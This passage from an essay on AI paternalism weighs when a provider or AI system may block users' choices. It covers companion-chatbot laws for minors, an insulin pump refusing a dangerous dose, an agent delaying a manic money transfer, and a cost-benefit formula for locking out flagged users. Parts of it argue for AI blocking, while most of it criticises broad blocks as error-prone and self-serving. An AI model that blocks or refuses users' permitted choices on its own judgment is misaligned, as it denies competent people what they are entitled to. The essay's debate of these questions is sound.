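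The time limits restrain the child, while the ban on excessive praise restrains the provider. The limits are still easier to justify than a similar limit on Gail, because the final decision rests with a parent, who knows the child and with whom the child can argue. They are harder to justify for a competent seventeen-year-old than for a younger child. The law makes some allowance for age, since its requirement that parents be able to disable access altogether covers only children under sixteen.

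Chinese regulators forbid providers from offering virtual partners or relatives to anyone under eighteen, and require parental consent for other human-like services for children under fourteen. They also require providers to offer time limits for minors, but don't set a number of hours. California's rules are more specific on this point, which doesn't fit Xin's contrast very well.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a harsher measure in 2025. It would have forbidden companies to make a companion chatbot available to children if it was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. DLA Piper (2025) reports that he thought this might amount to banning children from using chatbots at all. The milder new law has not yet taken effect, so it is too early to say whether it works.

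Rules for children can also restrict adults. Every operator in California must either establish its users' ages or treat them all as children. If Gail's provider treated everyone as a child, it would have to limit her to two hours a day until it actually knew she was an adult. This would be a minor nuisance if she could prove her age in a minute, but she might not want to reveal her identity to a company that hears her secrets. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected on privacy and free-speech grounds to another California law signed the same day, according to The Standard's *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*. That law bars platforms from showing children under sixteen endless feeds, autoplay and similar features.

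### Why a provider might be right to block

The strongest case for blocking resembles Ruth's injection. Stan has diabetes and wears a pump that uses AI to control his insulin. One night he orders an extra dose that would very probably leave him with brain damage. He knows this but wants to win a bet. The pump refuses the dose, which blocks him for the night because he has no other source of insulin until the pharmacy opens.

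Stan loses almost nothing if the pump blocks his choice, and the block may save his ability to run his life. No milder measure will do if he has already ignored the warnings. The manufacturer can check its predictions about insulin within hours, against the records of many other patients. No provider could do that for predictions about Paul's next ten years. Stan can also complain in the morning, when he will still be well and the pump will still work. A strict sovereignty theorist might object, though Feinberg would suspect that anyone making such a bet was drunk or unwell.

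Similarly, suppose a man in a manic episode tells his AI agent at three in the morning to send his savings to strangers. His family is asleep, and nobody else may find out until the money is gone. The agent could wait until noon and ask him again. Mill would probably allow this delay, which is like grabbing someone who is about to cross an unsafe bridge.

A maximiser would go much further than these cases. In general, she should approve of blocking the people a system has flagged if

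*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that a flagged person would suffer the loss, *e* is the chance that the block would prevent it, *L* is the size of the loss, and *c* is what the block costs each person in autonomy. Take the invented assistant that flagged 5,085 of its 100,000 users, of whom only 90 were in real danger. Let the loss halve someone's autonomy for ten years, which is 5 autonomy-years, and suppose that locking people out for a month has an even chance of preventing it. Then the lockouts save 90 × 0.5 × 5 = 225 autonomy-years. If a lockout takes away a tenth of a person's autonomy for the month, they cost 5,085 × 0.1 × 1/12, or about 42.

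So the maximiser would lock all of them out, including those flagged by mistake. She would change her mind if the lockout lasted a year and took away a fifth of each person's autonomy, since it would then take away 1,017 autonomy-years in total. But her argument for the shorter lockout shows that a high rate of false alarms doesn't rule out blocking in every case. Blocking may still be worthwhile if it is brief and the loss it is meant to prevent is terrible.

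A sovereignty theorist would reply that the provider has locked out thousands of competent people, none of whom agreed to it, for the sake of about forty-five others. Raz can make a similar objection without rejecting all weighing. The lockout has subjected each person locked out to the provider's will, and the danger to someone else on the provider's list is a poor explanation for keeping a man from reading his own email.

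### Mistakes at scale and interested providers

When Paul's sister misjudges what is good for him, she is wrong about one person, but a provider's mistake applies to everyone who meets the same description. Suppose a provider treats giving away most of one's savings as a sign of mental breakdown. The rule would flag some people in manic episodes, but it would also flag women like Teresa, who are giving up their property to join a religious order. All of them would be affected at once, and switching to another company that had built its service on the same model would not help them.

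The provider is also more likely to hear about choices it wrongly allowed than about choices it wrongly blocked. Teresa might come back at fifty and complain that it let her go, but if it stops her, she can't know what she missed. So the provider will probably block more choices over time.

Blocking may also drive away the people it is supposed to help. Someone who knows that admitting to debt could get his account frozen or his brother called will stop admitting it. He then loses even the advice, the one form of help nobody had reason to object to.

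The provider's own interests make these problems worse, because "autonomy" is vague enough for a company to define it in ways that suit its business. A company that sells AI companions can say that Gail's six hours a day are part of a life she has chosen, and that a rival's companion is making her dependent. If a company runs financial agents, it can block her from moving her records to a competitor and say, perhaps sincerely, that the transfer would expose her to fraud and that blocking it protects her future options.

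Social media companies already make arguments of this general kind. Meta objected to California's restrictions on feeds for young people, and CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* quotes its spokesman as saying that "a tailored experience" is part of what makes its platforms valuable for teenagers. He may be right, but the company's view of what is valuable for young people is hard to treat as disinterested, because the month before it had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed features to addict children.

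Companies don't always resist restraint. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI publicly supported the law named after Adam Raine, although his parents are suing the company. But supporting a law that legislators wrote and prosecutors can enforce is very different from a company writing its own definition of autonomy and enforcing it on its customers.

These objections are much weaker against Stan's pump. The manufacturer makes a narrow prediction that doctors can check, the block ends in the morning, and the company's only gain from keeping his insulin at the right level is that he stays alive and remains a customer. The objections apply strongly to a provider that blocks people for years because of its own view of how they should live. A provider that thinks such a block would help could offer it to users in advance and let them set its terms, as Priya did. If hardly anyone signed up,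 that would be reason to doubt that the block protected users' autonomy.
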